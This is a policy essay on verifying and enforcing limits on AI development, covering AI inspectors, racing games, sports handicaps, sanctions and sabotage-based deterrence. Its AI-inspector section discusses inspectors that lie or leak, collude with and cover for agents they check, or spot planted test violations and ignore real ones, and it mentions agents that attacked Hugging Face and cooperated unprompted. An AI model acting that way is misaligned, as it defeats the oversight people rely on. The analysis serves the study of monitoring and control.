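The chance that any one person would blow the whistle is unknown and depends on rewards, loyalty and fear. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, yet the public did not learn of it until 1945, partly because most workers did not know what they were making. Soviet intelligence learned of it earlier from spies inside the project. If AI agents did most of the research, a secret AI project might need only 20 people, and whistleblowing would then be the weakest of the layers that are ready now.

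### AI inspectors

Inspectors could use AI as well. Anthropic has had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform. If each agent wrote 50,000 words a day, it would take 15,000 people, each reading 100,000 words a day, to keep up. AI inspectors could read everything, compare it with the chip logs and refer suspicious cases to people.

AI inspectors might also ease the problem of secrecy. An AI inspector running on a computer guarded by both sides could study a company's private code, answer one agreed question and then be deleted, so it couldn't reveal the code later as a human inspector could. Both sides would first have to be confident that nobody had trained it to lie or leak, and no current method can prove that.

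Using several AI inspectors may add less protection than it seems to. If two inspectors each miss 10% of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of violations will get past both. If they are based on the same model or trained on similar data, they may overlook the same violations, and nearly 10% may get past both. An inspector based on the same model as the agents it checks might also share their aims and cover for them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without anyone asking them to, so collusion is a realistic worry. Using models from competing developers should reduce both problems, though many developers train on much the same public text.

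Human inspectors can measure some of these failures by planting violations and counting how many an AI inspector misses. If it found 45 of 50 planted cases, its miss rate would be about 10%, with a plausible range of 3% to 22%. The result would apply only to the kinds of cheating people had thought to plant, and a model that recognised the planted cases might report those and ignore real ones. People would still have to re-examine a random sample of what the AI inspector had cleared.

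An AI inspector also has to understand the work it is checking. That should be feasible while all the systems are close in ability, but a party that had secretly broken the limit might have agents more capable than any inspector available to the others. Chip counts and power readings would be more reliable in that case, because they do not require the inspector to be more capable than the system it is looking for.

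## When keeping to a shared limit pays

Inspection deters only parties that expect to lose by being caught. The fifth premise is that each party does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. Whether this is true depends largely on how much of capability's value comes from having more of it than others.

### Races for rank

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on how much of them other people have. A review of the book in The Harvard Crimson (1977) gave the example of a man in a circus crowd who stands on tiptoe to see better. Soon everyone is on tiptoe, and nobody sees better than before.

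Another economist, Thomas Schelling, had found the same problem in ice hockey. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a serious head injury to a Boston player, at a time when few professionals wore helmets. Players said they went without them out of vanity and fear of ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Yet in secret ballots they almost always favour making helmets compulsory, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). These choices are consistent because a player who wears a helmet alone may be at a slight disadvantage against bareheaded opponents, while under a rule everyone has the same handicap and is better protected.

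Robert Frank, also an economist, made this into a general case for restraint. His *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) argues that people care more about rank in some kinds of spending than in others, and that this leads to arms races over the kinds where rank matters more. Real arms races fit the pattern well. In a later paper, summarised in *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), Frank argues that countries can spend heavily on weapons without changing their relative positions, so an arms control agreement could leave all of them better off.

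AI capability is partly a positional good. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) writes a state's security as:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

If ψ is above zero, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure for as long as its rival carries on. The paper concludes that both states will cut safety work to the lowest workable level. But the formula covers only security, and leaves out benefits such as a new medicine, which cures the same number of patients whether or not a rival country has it too.

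### A worked example

Suppose that each of many developers chooses a capability, C, and receives:

payoff = C + 3 × (C − average) − C²/2

The first term is the value of capability in itself, the second is the value of being ahead, and the third is a loss that grows faster as C rises. One developer among many barely affects the average, so an extra unit of capability adds 1 + 3 = 4 to its payoff and subtracts C. Its best choice is therefore C = 4, whatever the others do. When everyone chooses 4, nobody is ahead, and each gets 4 − 8 = −4. If they chose together, they would ignore rank and pick C = 1, which gives each of them 0.5.

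The developers all prefer the cap to the race, but each would do even better by breaking it alone. A developer that secretly goes to 4 while the rest stay at 1 gets 4 + 9 − 8 = 5, ten times its reward for complying.

Now suppose that a detected breach ends the agreement and brings back the race. This threat is believable, because 4 is every developer's best choice once the cap has gone. If q is the probability of detection, complying pays better when:

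q > (cheating − complying) ÷ (cheating − racing)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is (5 − 0.5) ÷ (5 + 4) = 0.5, so detection has to be more likely than not.

The other developers can punish a breach only if they detect it and respond before the cheat's lead becomes decisive. If w is the chance that the lead becomes decisive before they respond, the condition becomes q × (1 − w) > 0.5.

| Chance that the lead is decisive first (w) | Detection rate needed |
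|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 83% |
| 0.5 or more | No rate is enough |

In the last row, the agreement would fail even with perfect inspection. The table also makes the cap look easier to sustain, because it values a decisive lead at 5, the same as any other successful breach. If a decisive lead were worth 20, a w of only 0.1 would raise the required detection rate from 56% to 74%.

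A looser cap is easier to enforce. For a cap at level c, the same steps give q × (1 − w) > (4 − c)/6. Raising the cap from 1 to 2 would leave each developer with 0 instead of 0.5, a loss of one-ninth of what they gain by avoiding the race. The required detection rate would fall from 50% to 33% if w is zero, and the cap could hold for any w below two-thirds. Negotiators who doubt their inspectors' ability to detect violations should probably propose a looser cap.

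Frank prefers charging for positional spending to banning it, and models the charge on pollution charges. In this example, a charge of 3 per unit of capability would lead every developer to choose 1 unit voluntarily. But the collector would still have to measure capability, and developers would have the usual reasons to hide some of it.

The 50% threshold comes from the payoffs and isn't an estimate for AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, with illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout and 1.0 for racing. With these payoffs, the same formula gives a threshold of about 32%. Gan points out that a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time at that detection rate. A low detection rate may discourage a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but it offers little protection against one that doesn't.

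### Later rounds, head starts and benefits

Real parties would deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the developers in the example choose again every year, each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the race, once resumed, never ends. With w at zero, an 11% chance of detection each year is then enough to deter cheating, because a developer that cheats risks all its future gains from cooperation.

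Reputation helps in a similar way. If a developer exposed as a cheat also loses 5 in trade and trust, the single-round threshold falls from 50% to 32%.

Both effects depend on the cheater still needing the others afterwards. If a decisive lead brings 5 in every later year and w is 0.4 a year, the repeated version requires 85% detection, slightly more than the single round did. Repeated dealings and reputation support many ordinary agreements, but they are much weaker deterrents when one breach might settle the contest permanently.

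In Gan's model, both countries accept monitoring only if it costs them less than they gain from cooperating. Their stocks of chips keep growing while capability is frozen, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to reach the frontier. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started immediately, but under six if it started after two years. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on, and in the main example the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefit after 18.9 months. Halving that cost keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but it seems right that monitoring becomes harder to justify over time under any deal that freezes capability and lets chips accumulate.

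Closer rivals have less time to respond if one of them cheats. A follower with the leader's compute, still six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, the two countries would never find an agreement worth signing. If they were exactly equal, any secret advance would put the cheat ahead at once, so the prospects for an agreement would depend on how big a lead has to be before it is decisive. No agreement could start if six months of full-speed progress were enough, but one could last about a year if it took twelve. This is awkward for supporters of parity, because a cheat has the least ground to make up when rivals are equal.

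Parties that start unequal may not want the same cap. Suppose one developer in the worked example has a head start that makes its first two units of capability free. In a race it would reach a capability of 6 and get a payoff of 4, but a common cap of 1 would give it a payoff of only 1. It would refuse to sign, although everyone else would gain by signing. It might sign if it could keep its lead, but then the agreement would not produce parity.

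A strict cap can also leave developers worse off than a race if capability is valuable enough apart from rank. Suppose AI could cure so many diseases that each unit of capability were worth 5 in itself instead of 1. The developers would then do best jointly at a capability level of 5, where each would get a payoff of 12.5. A race would take them to level 8 and give each a payoff of 8, while a cap fixed at level 1 would give each only 4.5. Someone who expects AI to bring enormous benefits can therefore accept the argument about positional goods and still reject a particular cap.

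### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

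Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.4, e = 0.5 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. When the teams know all the capabilities, the leader lowers its safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it:

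leader's safety = lead ÷ e (up to a maximum of 1)

When e = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 takes a 70% risk of disaster. If it has no lead, its safety level is zero and disaster is certain, so parity that everyone can see is the worst position in the model.

This is a serious objection to measuring and publishing capabilities before anyone has agreed on a limit, because companies might learn only that the race is close. It would also apply if an agreement collapsed and each side kept what the inspectors had found. It is a weaker objection to checking a limit that the parties can enforce, because the teams in the model choose their safety levels once, in secret, and nobody can respond to the choice. Inspectors who reported only whether each party had complied would also not reveal who was ahead. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs. They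 also find an exception in which open information is safer than private information, when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill (last row of the table).

Information is more helpful in later models that let rivals respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance until each chooses to stop for good, and pushing the frontier forward risks disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, provided the danger eventually outweighs the gain from advancing alone. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

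Faster news can still do harm when trust is low. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the discount rate is 10% a year and a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The firms can agree to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, the agreement fails because each firm would rather race on until it sees the other stop. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in inspection could therefore make things worse, even where a larger one would help.

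### Restraint out of self-interest

Keeping to a limit may be each party's own best choice if everyone expects the race to end in a disaster that kills the winner too. The discussion so far has mostly covered downsides of racing that a party might accept for a chance to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing overestimate its rewards and underestimate its dangers, and that one country's racing makes others more likely to race.

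Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this argument as a game between two states. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how bad the states think losing control of AI would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If they think it would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it much less, both race. In between, it may be stable for both to pause and also for both to race, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to try to overtake.

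A pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller or when there is some doubt that superintelligence is possible. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal, as Armstrong and Gan also found using other methods. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that fear of AI is growing. However, decision-makers have to share that fear, and a government confident in its own engineers may put the risk far below 15%.

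Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out how much danger it would take for two firms that care only about profit. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. The result depends on the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster would strike during a race:

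- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace
- above (1 − g)α, racing by both firms is no longer stable, but a safe pace is
- between the two, either outcome is stable

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a smaller danger is enough to hold the firms back. The middle range, where both firms could be safe but may race instead, is (1 − g)β wide, so it widens the more one firm's progress hurts the other.

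In that range, a safe pace can also depend on how soon each firm learns about the other's unreleased models, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening this delay with embedded evaluators. Their analysis includes only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so firms that also cared about the lives lost would need less incentive to keep to a safe pace.

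Mistrust can keep parties racing even when they would all rather stop. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that rivalry affects people's choices apart from their appetite for risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but added to a personal risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experiment linked unsafe choices to attitudes to risk, but also to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. However, each participant bore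 only their own risk, as in the earlier race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), so the experiment could not show whether a shared danger would have made them more careful.

Fear of disaster can weaken enforcement by making the threat to resume racing unbelievable. In the worked example, a developer that discovers a breach does best by racing. But in one version of Gan's model, a renewed race at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather stay paused and let the follower overtake it. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk is low enough that the leader would carry out its threat, and the agreement can hold until a little after month ten. During those first six months, the two countries would need a response to cheating that they feared less than a race.

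## Handicapping leaders and helping laggards

A common cap does little for a developer that lacks the money or chips to reach it. A regulator could instead slow whoever is ahead or help whoever is behind. Motor racing does both, and its officials have long dealt with teams that try to exploit the rules.

### Why a handicap rewards weakness

Suppose officials measure each competitor's lead and cancel a share of it, h:

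final lead = true lead − h × measured lead

If a handicap removes a fraction h of any advantage officials can see, a competitor that openly improves by 10 points keeps 10 × (1 − h) points, while one that hides 10 points it already has gains 10 × h.

| Share of the lead cancelled (h) | Kept from an improvement of 10 | Gained by hiding 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

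As officials bring competitors closer to full parity, competitors have less reason to improve and more reason to hide their capabilities. Helping laggards has the same effect, since competitors that look weaker get more help. A cap also encourages hiding, but only among competitors near the limit. People who want AI to slow down might welcome the weaker incentive to improve, but they would still have to deal with competitors hiding their capabilities.

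### Balancing racing cars

In the top class of the World Endurance Championship, which includes the 24 Hours of Le Mans, manufacturers build very different cars. Officials then add weight to the faster ones or reduce their power, a system called balance of performance. They first measure properties such as drag and downforce in a wind tunnel. *Moving target* (Kilbey, 2026) describes the second stage, which uses lap times from recent races. Officials look at a percentage of each car's best laps and correct for drivers who were saving fuel or tyres. A new car has no race record, so in 2026 officials set Genesis's first car to match the best car in the field.

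The adjustments can be large. At Fuji in 2025, the Peugeot and Aston Martin cars were 39 kg lighter than the Ferrari and had 40 kW more power below 250 km/h, according to The Race's *WEC's divisive 'success handicap' plan explained*. Yet Ferrari had won the first four rounds that year. Pierre Fillon, president of the club that organises Le Mans, admitted that trying to equalise every car perfectly had produced "an overcorrection that created performance gaps".

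Officials stopped publishing the weight and power tables in 2026. They also refused to tell manufacturers early how they would set the figures for Le Mans, because they feared manufacturers would sandbag in the two races before it. Secrecy makes the system harder to manipulate, but outsiders can no longer check whether it is fair. Sportscar365's *Ferrari Calling for BoP to be Removed in 2030 Regulations* reports that Ferrari wants the next rules, due in 2030, to be tight enough to reduce or end the balancing.

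A well-documented case of suspected sandbagging occurred at the 24-hour race at Daytona, Florida, in January 2016. Rival manufacturers noticed the Lamborghinis' speed in practice and asked the organiser, IMSA, to adjust the cars before the start, but IMSA chose to wait and watch. In the race, one Lamborghini's fastest lap was 1.343 seconds quicker than the winning Audi's, and Lamborghinis set 72 of the 75 highest top speeds, according to RACER's *IMSA* (2016).

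IMSA removed the Lamborghinis' engines and tested them against the Audi engine, which had the same basic design. RACER's sources blamed the air restrictor, which limits the air reaching the engine. The Lamborghinis had a version that Audi had agreed to stop using after IMSA found it gave more power than expected, and one source put the gain at up to 40 horsepower. IMSA fined Lamborghini $25,000 and added five minutes to each car's race time, which lowered only two of the five cars in the results. In RACER's *Lamborghini questions Daytona penalty* (2016), Lamborghini replied that its cars had passed every technical check and respected the balance IMSA had set.

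IMSA's rule against sandbagging covers false data and attempts to influence the balancing. It also lets officials penalise a car for "a level of performance beyond the expected result", so they don't have to prove intent. That makes the rule much easier to enforce, but a team could also be penalised for an honest breakthrough. Evaluators of AI could similarly penalise a developer whose agents did far better in use than in tests. But a developer could use its hidden ability on private research, whereas a racing team has to go fast in public to win.

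Officials can discourage teams from faking weakness by basing the handicap on results, since a team then has to lose races to look slow. In the 2019–20 endurance season, the handicap slowed each car by 0.008 seconds per kilometre for every point it had over the last-placed car. On a 5 km circuit, that meant one second a lap for a car with a 25-point lead. Toyota, the dominant team, lost two races to the much smaller Rebellion. Organisers considered a similar handicap for 2026 but decided against it. Pit Debrief's *BoP explained* points out that in a season of only eight races, teams might have held back to manage their results.

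### Formula One's budget and testing limits

Formula One mostly limits what teams put into their cars. Its governing body, the FIA, introduced a cost cap in 2021, and the FIA's *Formula 1 Financial Regulations* (2024) list competitive balance first among the cap's aims. A second set of limits covers testing of a car's aerodynamics, and the champions get the smallest allowance. The FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026) rules give these limits for each of the year's six testing periods:

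| Place in the championship | Share of the base limit | Wind-tunnel runs | Car shapes simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 224 | 1,400 |
| 5th | 90% | 288 | 1,800 |
| 10th or lower, or new | 115% | 368 | 2,300 |

The FIA also sets a compute quota for the simulations, which it calculates from the number of processor cores, their clock speed and the running time. Work an outside firm does for a team counts against that team's limit. Teams report within 14 days of each period and store the simulated shapes for two years. A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess in the next period, so using 325 runs instead of 320 would leave it with at most 270. A team that finishes lower gets more testing but loses points and prize money, so losing deliberately makes little sense.

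This is a working compute quota with a built-in handicap, but the same scale might close gaps between AI developers only slowly. The last-placed developer would have 1.64 times the leader's compute. If doubling research effort made progress about 1.4 times as fast, the laggard would improve about 28% faster than the leader. If the leader started twice as capable and improved by 50% a year, the laggard would improve by 64% a year and need nearly eight years to catch up, even if it kept its full allowance throughout.

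Red Bull broke the cost cap in the first year it applied. The team reported costs of £114.3 million against a cap of £118.0 million, but had wrongly left out or adjusted £5.6 million. According to the FIA's *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32*, this put it £1.86 million, or 1.6%, over the cap. If the team had treated a tax credit correctly, the excess would have been 0.37%. The mistakes included catering, bonuses and the use of inventories, and the FIA found no evidence of dishonesty.

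Red Bull paid a $7 million fine and lost 10% of its aerodynamic testing allowance for a year, which would cut a champion's allowance from 70% to 63% of the baseline. The settlement came in October 2022, almost ten months after the 2021 spending year ended, and Red Bull's driver Max Verstappen kept his 2021 title. The penalty was in force for most of the 2023 season, when the team won 21 of 22 races, according to DriverDB's *How F1 teams broke the ground effect era*.

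In 2026 the FIA added help for makers of weaker engines. Under the scheme in the FIA's *Power Ups* (2026), a manufacturer whose combustion engine is at least 2% behind the best gets one extra upgrade that season and another the next. If the engine is at least 4% behind, the manufacturer gets two in each of those seasons. In both cases, it may also spend more than the cost cap would otherwise allow.

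The first ranking put Red Bull's engine on top and gave Mercedes an upgrade, although Mercedes-powered cars had won every race so far. Red Bull objected, and the FIA agreed to review its figures, according to NewsOn1's *FIA delays ADUO verdict amid Red Bull fury* (2026). The official results in August still ranked Red Bull first. The Race's *ADUO F1 engine upgrades decision revealed* explains that the index ignores batteries and electrical energy management, which also affect a car's speed. Former driver Anthony Davidson warned in RacingNews365's *F1 teams warned over 'dangerous path'* that manufacturers might sandbag to qualify for help.

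### Salaries paid as investments

English rugby's top league caps what clubs pay their players. Saracens, its strongest club at the time, exceeded the cap in three consecutive seasons, by more than £1.1 million, about £98,000 and £906,000. Sky Sports' *Revealed* reports that the club's owner, Nigel Wray, had put £1.3 million into joint property ventures with players. Some of these ventures were listed in Britain's public company register, and the Daily Mail reported on them in March 2019.

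The league brought charges that June, after a nine-month investigation. Sport24's *Rugby chiefs publish report on Saracens salary cap breaches* (2020) reports that Wray argued that investment is not salary, but a disciplinary panel disagreed. The panel accepted that the breaches were not deliberate but called the club's failure to co-operate reckless. Saracens had settled an earlier charge of not co-operating in 2015. The panel fined the club £5.36 million and deducted 35 league points, according to Brick Court Chambers (2020). An AI developer could similarly disguise compute by investing in a cloud company that then gave it cheap access to chips.

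### Whether the rules make competition closer

Prince's *The Impact of FIA's 2022 Rule Changes on Competitive Balance* estimates that the standard deviation of Formula One lap times fell by 8.8% between 2021 and 2022. But new car-design rules took effect in 2022, and a master's thesis, *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, found that they obscured the effect of the sport's cost cap.

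Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One*, measured how much the order of drivers changes between the start and finish of each race. By this measure, the past two decades have been the least competitive since the championship began in 1950. They found no lasting change around 2021, when the cost cap began, but their main test needed about 11 seasons on each side of a change and they had only four under the cap. They also found none with a looser version of the test.

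Cars did become closer in speed. The slowest team of 2025 was on average only 1.369% slower than the fastest over a single lap, the smallest gap this century. Yet only four teams won races under the 2022–25 rules. In a contest for first place, a very small advantage can win almost everything, so a parity rule that tolerates a 10% gap might permit complete domination.

Past spending also continues to give teams an advantage. In *Why F1 is still a game of haves vs have nots*, Straw (2026) reports that the same four teams took 85% of the points in the opening races of 2026. They had built better facilities and accumulated more knowledge before the cap, and they keep learning while the others catch up. He expects the cap to take more than a decade to have its full effect.

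### Helping the others catch up

AI laggards already gain from imitating leaders, and governments could speed this up by funding shared research, giving smaller developers time on public supercomputers, or ordering leaders to license their technology. In 1956 an American antitrust settlement made the telephone monopoly AT&T license its existing patents, most of them free of charge. But much of what an AI leader knows is in unpublished methods and its staff's experience, so an effective licence would have to include teaching.

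Publishing a model's weights transfers capability faster than any of these, at least to developers with enough chips to run it. Unlike access to a supercomputer, which a government can withdraw, weights cannot be recalled once thousands of people have copied them. Users can also train away the model's safeguards.

Helping laggards also gives more developers dangerous abilities. If each developer independently had a 1% chance a year of causing a serious accident or losing its model to criminals, the yearly chance of at least one such event would be about 3% with three developers and 26% with thirty. Closer rivals may also take more risks, as in the race model.

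Sharing can also speed up the whole field. If five developers each make four different discoveries a year and share them all, each advances by twenty discoveries a year instead of four. They remain equal, but all move five times as fast. Sharing therefore works better alongside a cap or speed limit than in place of one.

Developers could share only safety research, but it is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT.

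### The nuclear exchange

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a precedent for trading technology for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits countries that have the technology to share it. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, though they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty therefore compensates the other countries for accepting a gap in military power without closing that gap.

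Help given for peaceful purposes can still spread dangerous abilities. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by restricting exports of the most sensitive equipment. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2009 that civilian help makes countries more likely to start weapons programmes, but Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes rarely go on to build weapons, partly because they have more to lose from sanctions.

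A supplier can sell reactor fuel enriched to about 5% without handing over the plant that could enrich it to weapons grade. The nearest equivalent in AI is to let others use a model on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can watch for misuse and cut off access. That could spread medicines and other benefits, and might persuade weaker countries to accept inspections. But those countries would still depend on the supplier, and a country that wanted parity for its own security would probably refuse.

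### What sport has that AI lacks

Racing teams accept handicaps because one regulator controls the championship, and a team that refuses them cannot compete. AI developers answer to different governments, and a developer that left an agreement could keep improving its systems. A racing regulator can also seize an engine and take it apart. Embedded evaluators have begun to work at AI companies, but on terms the companies set, and examining a model's internals does not yet reveal everything it can do.

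Sports competitions also reset periodically. Points return to zero each season, Formula One recalculates its testing allowances twice a year, and Japan's Super GT series removes all success ballast for the final race. Big teams stay ahead because they keep their knowledge and facilities, but last year's winner gets no head start in the next race. Self-improving agents would keep their whole lead and might use it to grow faster.

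Restarts also make mistakes easier to correct. The Le Mans organisers could revise their balancing after a bad season. But if an AI regulator slowed the wrong developer because its index left out something important, the real leader might be too far ahead to catch before the next measurement.

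## Responding to a breach, and who could do it

The sixth premise is that once a breach is found, someone can punish or reverse it in time, and without becoming the dominant power that the parties feared. Possible responses range from a public statement to an air strike.

### What the others could do

These are rough estimates, and the times start once the others have decided to act.

| Response | How soon it could work | What the offender would keep |
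|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Hours or days | All its capability |
| Fines and damages | Months to years | Everything except the money |
| Loss of rented chips | Hours | Any copy of the model held elsewhere |
| Ban on new chips | Months | The chips it already has |
| Order to delete a model | Days to years | Hidden copies and know-how |
| Release of the others from the limit | Months | Its lead |
| Sabotage or attack | Minutes to weeks, after long preparation | Backups and know-how |

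Exposure can cost a company customers and staff, but it also tells every rival that someone has pulled ahead, which may restart the race.

Fines would have to be enormous to deter a breach. If a breach were worth $100 billion and the authorities had an even chance of proving it, only a fine above $200 billion would make it unprofitable on average. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Courts are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies almost five years later. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but only if a law already forbids the conduct. Liability for damages usually applies only after someone has been hurt.

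Cutting off supplies can work much faster. In April 2018 the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports. Within about a month, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. But ZTE needed a constant flow of parts, whereas an AI developer can keep using chips it already owns. The developer would lose that advantage if its chips ran only with a licence. If each licence lasted 30 days, refusing to renew them would stop the chips after 15 days on average.

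The other parties could also stop observing the limit. Britain, France and the United States wrote this response into a 1936 naval treaty. In 1938, when Japan refused to reveal the size of its new battleships, they raised their own limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The first American battleship of the larger size entered service in 1943.

Matching a cheat's speed doesn't remove its lead. In the earlier speed-limit example, a cheat is 2.8 times as capable as the others after six months. If the others then also began doubling their capability every three months, the ratio would stay at 2.8. The ratio would keep growing if greater capability sped up research enough.

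### Why capability is hard to take back

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Inspectors could check its account by adding up the enriched uranium. The same method wouldn't work for an AI model, because a model can be copied any number of times. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

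Regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Nobody can prove that a company has kept no copy, but such an order works reasonably well against a company that would lose more by disobeying than the model is worth.

Even complete deletion of the model would not remove the staff's knowledge of how to build it. Suppose a cheat used 10^26 operations to reach a breakthrough, nine-tenths of them on experiments that failed. Rebuilding the deleted model would take only the remaining 10^25, about a month's work for the hidden project of 10,000 chips described earlier. The cheat could rebuild it faster by training on text the old model had written. It would also keep whatever the model had already produced, such as better chip designs or passwords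 to other companies' networks.

Giving everyone else the improvement may be easier than taking it away from the offender. Inspectors could share the forbidden method with all parties, which would shrink the offender's lead and make cheating less worthwhile. But sharing the method would push every party past the limit, so it suits an agreement meant to prevent domination better than one meant to keep AI within human control. It would also come too late if the offender had already used its lead to seize something the others need.

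### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that sought sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. MAIM is attractive for the sixth premise because the powers restrain one another without a central enforcer.

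If only one state had AI scientists far better than any human, it might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrent, and the rivals could not rely on its promise never to use them. They would therefore have reason to interfere, and they have the means. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most AI companies have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

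Responses would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists poisoning a rival's models as a possible attack, and suggests that states may end up in such a regime by default.

Critics doubt that states could see enough of their rivals' AI work for deterrence to succeed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can track chips and data centres but may miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though they were watching Chinese AI closely. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point also questions whether rivals would recognise the critical threshold before someone crossed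 it.

A false alarm could start a war. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it is about to pull ahead. If a state watched 20 large, innocent projects and had a 1% chance each month of mistaking any given one for a breakout, it would have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99^240). Spying itself can also raise tensions because, like an inspection, it may reveal how to catch up.

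Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. States that cannot see what a rival is doing might attack anyway, and MAIM would give them reasons to accept inspections, dialogue and agreed steps. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, argues that this is circular. A state would need to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Attacking something unrelated to AI might solve this problem, but that policy would be much more dangerous.

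It is also hard to set the threshold for a response. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear line. Hendrycks's main example of a line for AI is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this comes so late that it leaves little room for error, and that a developer could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line", the further it gets from the danger it is meant to capture.

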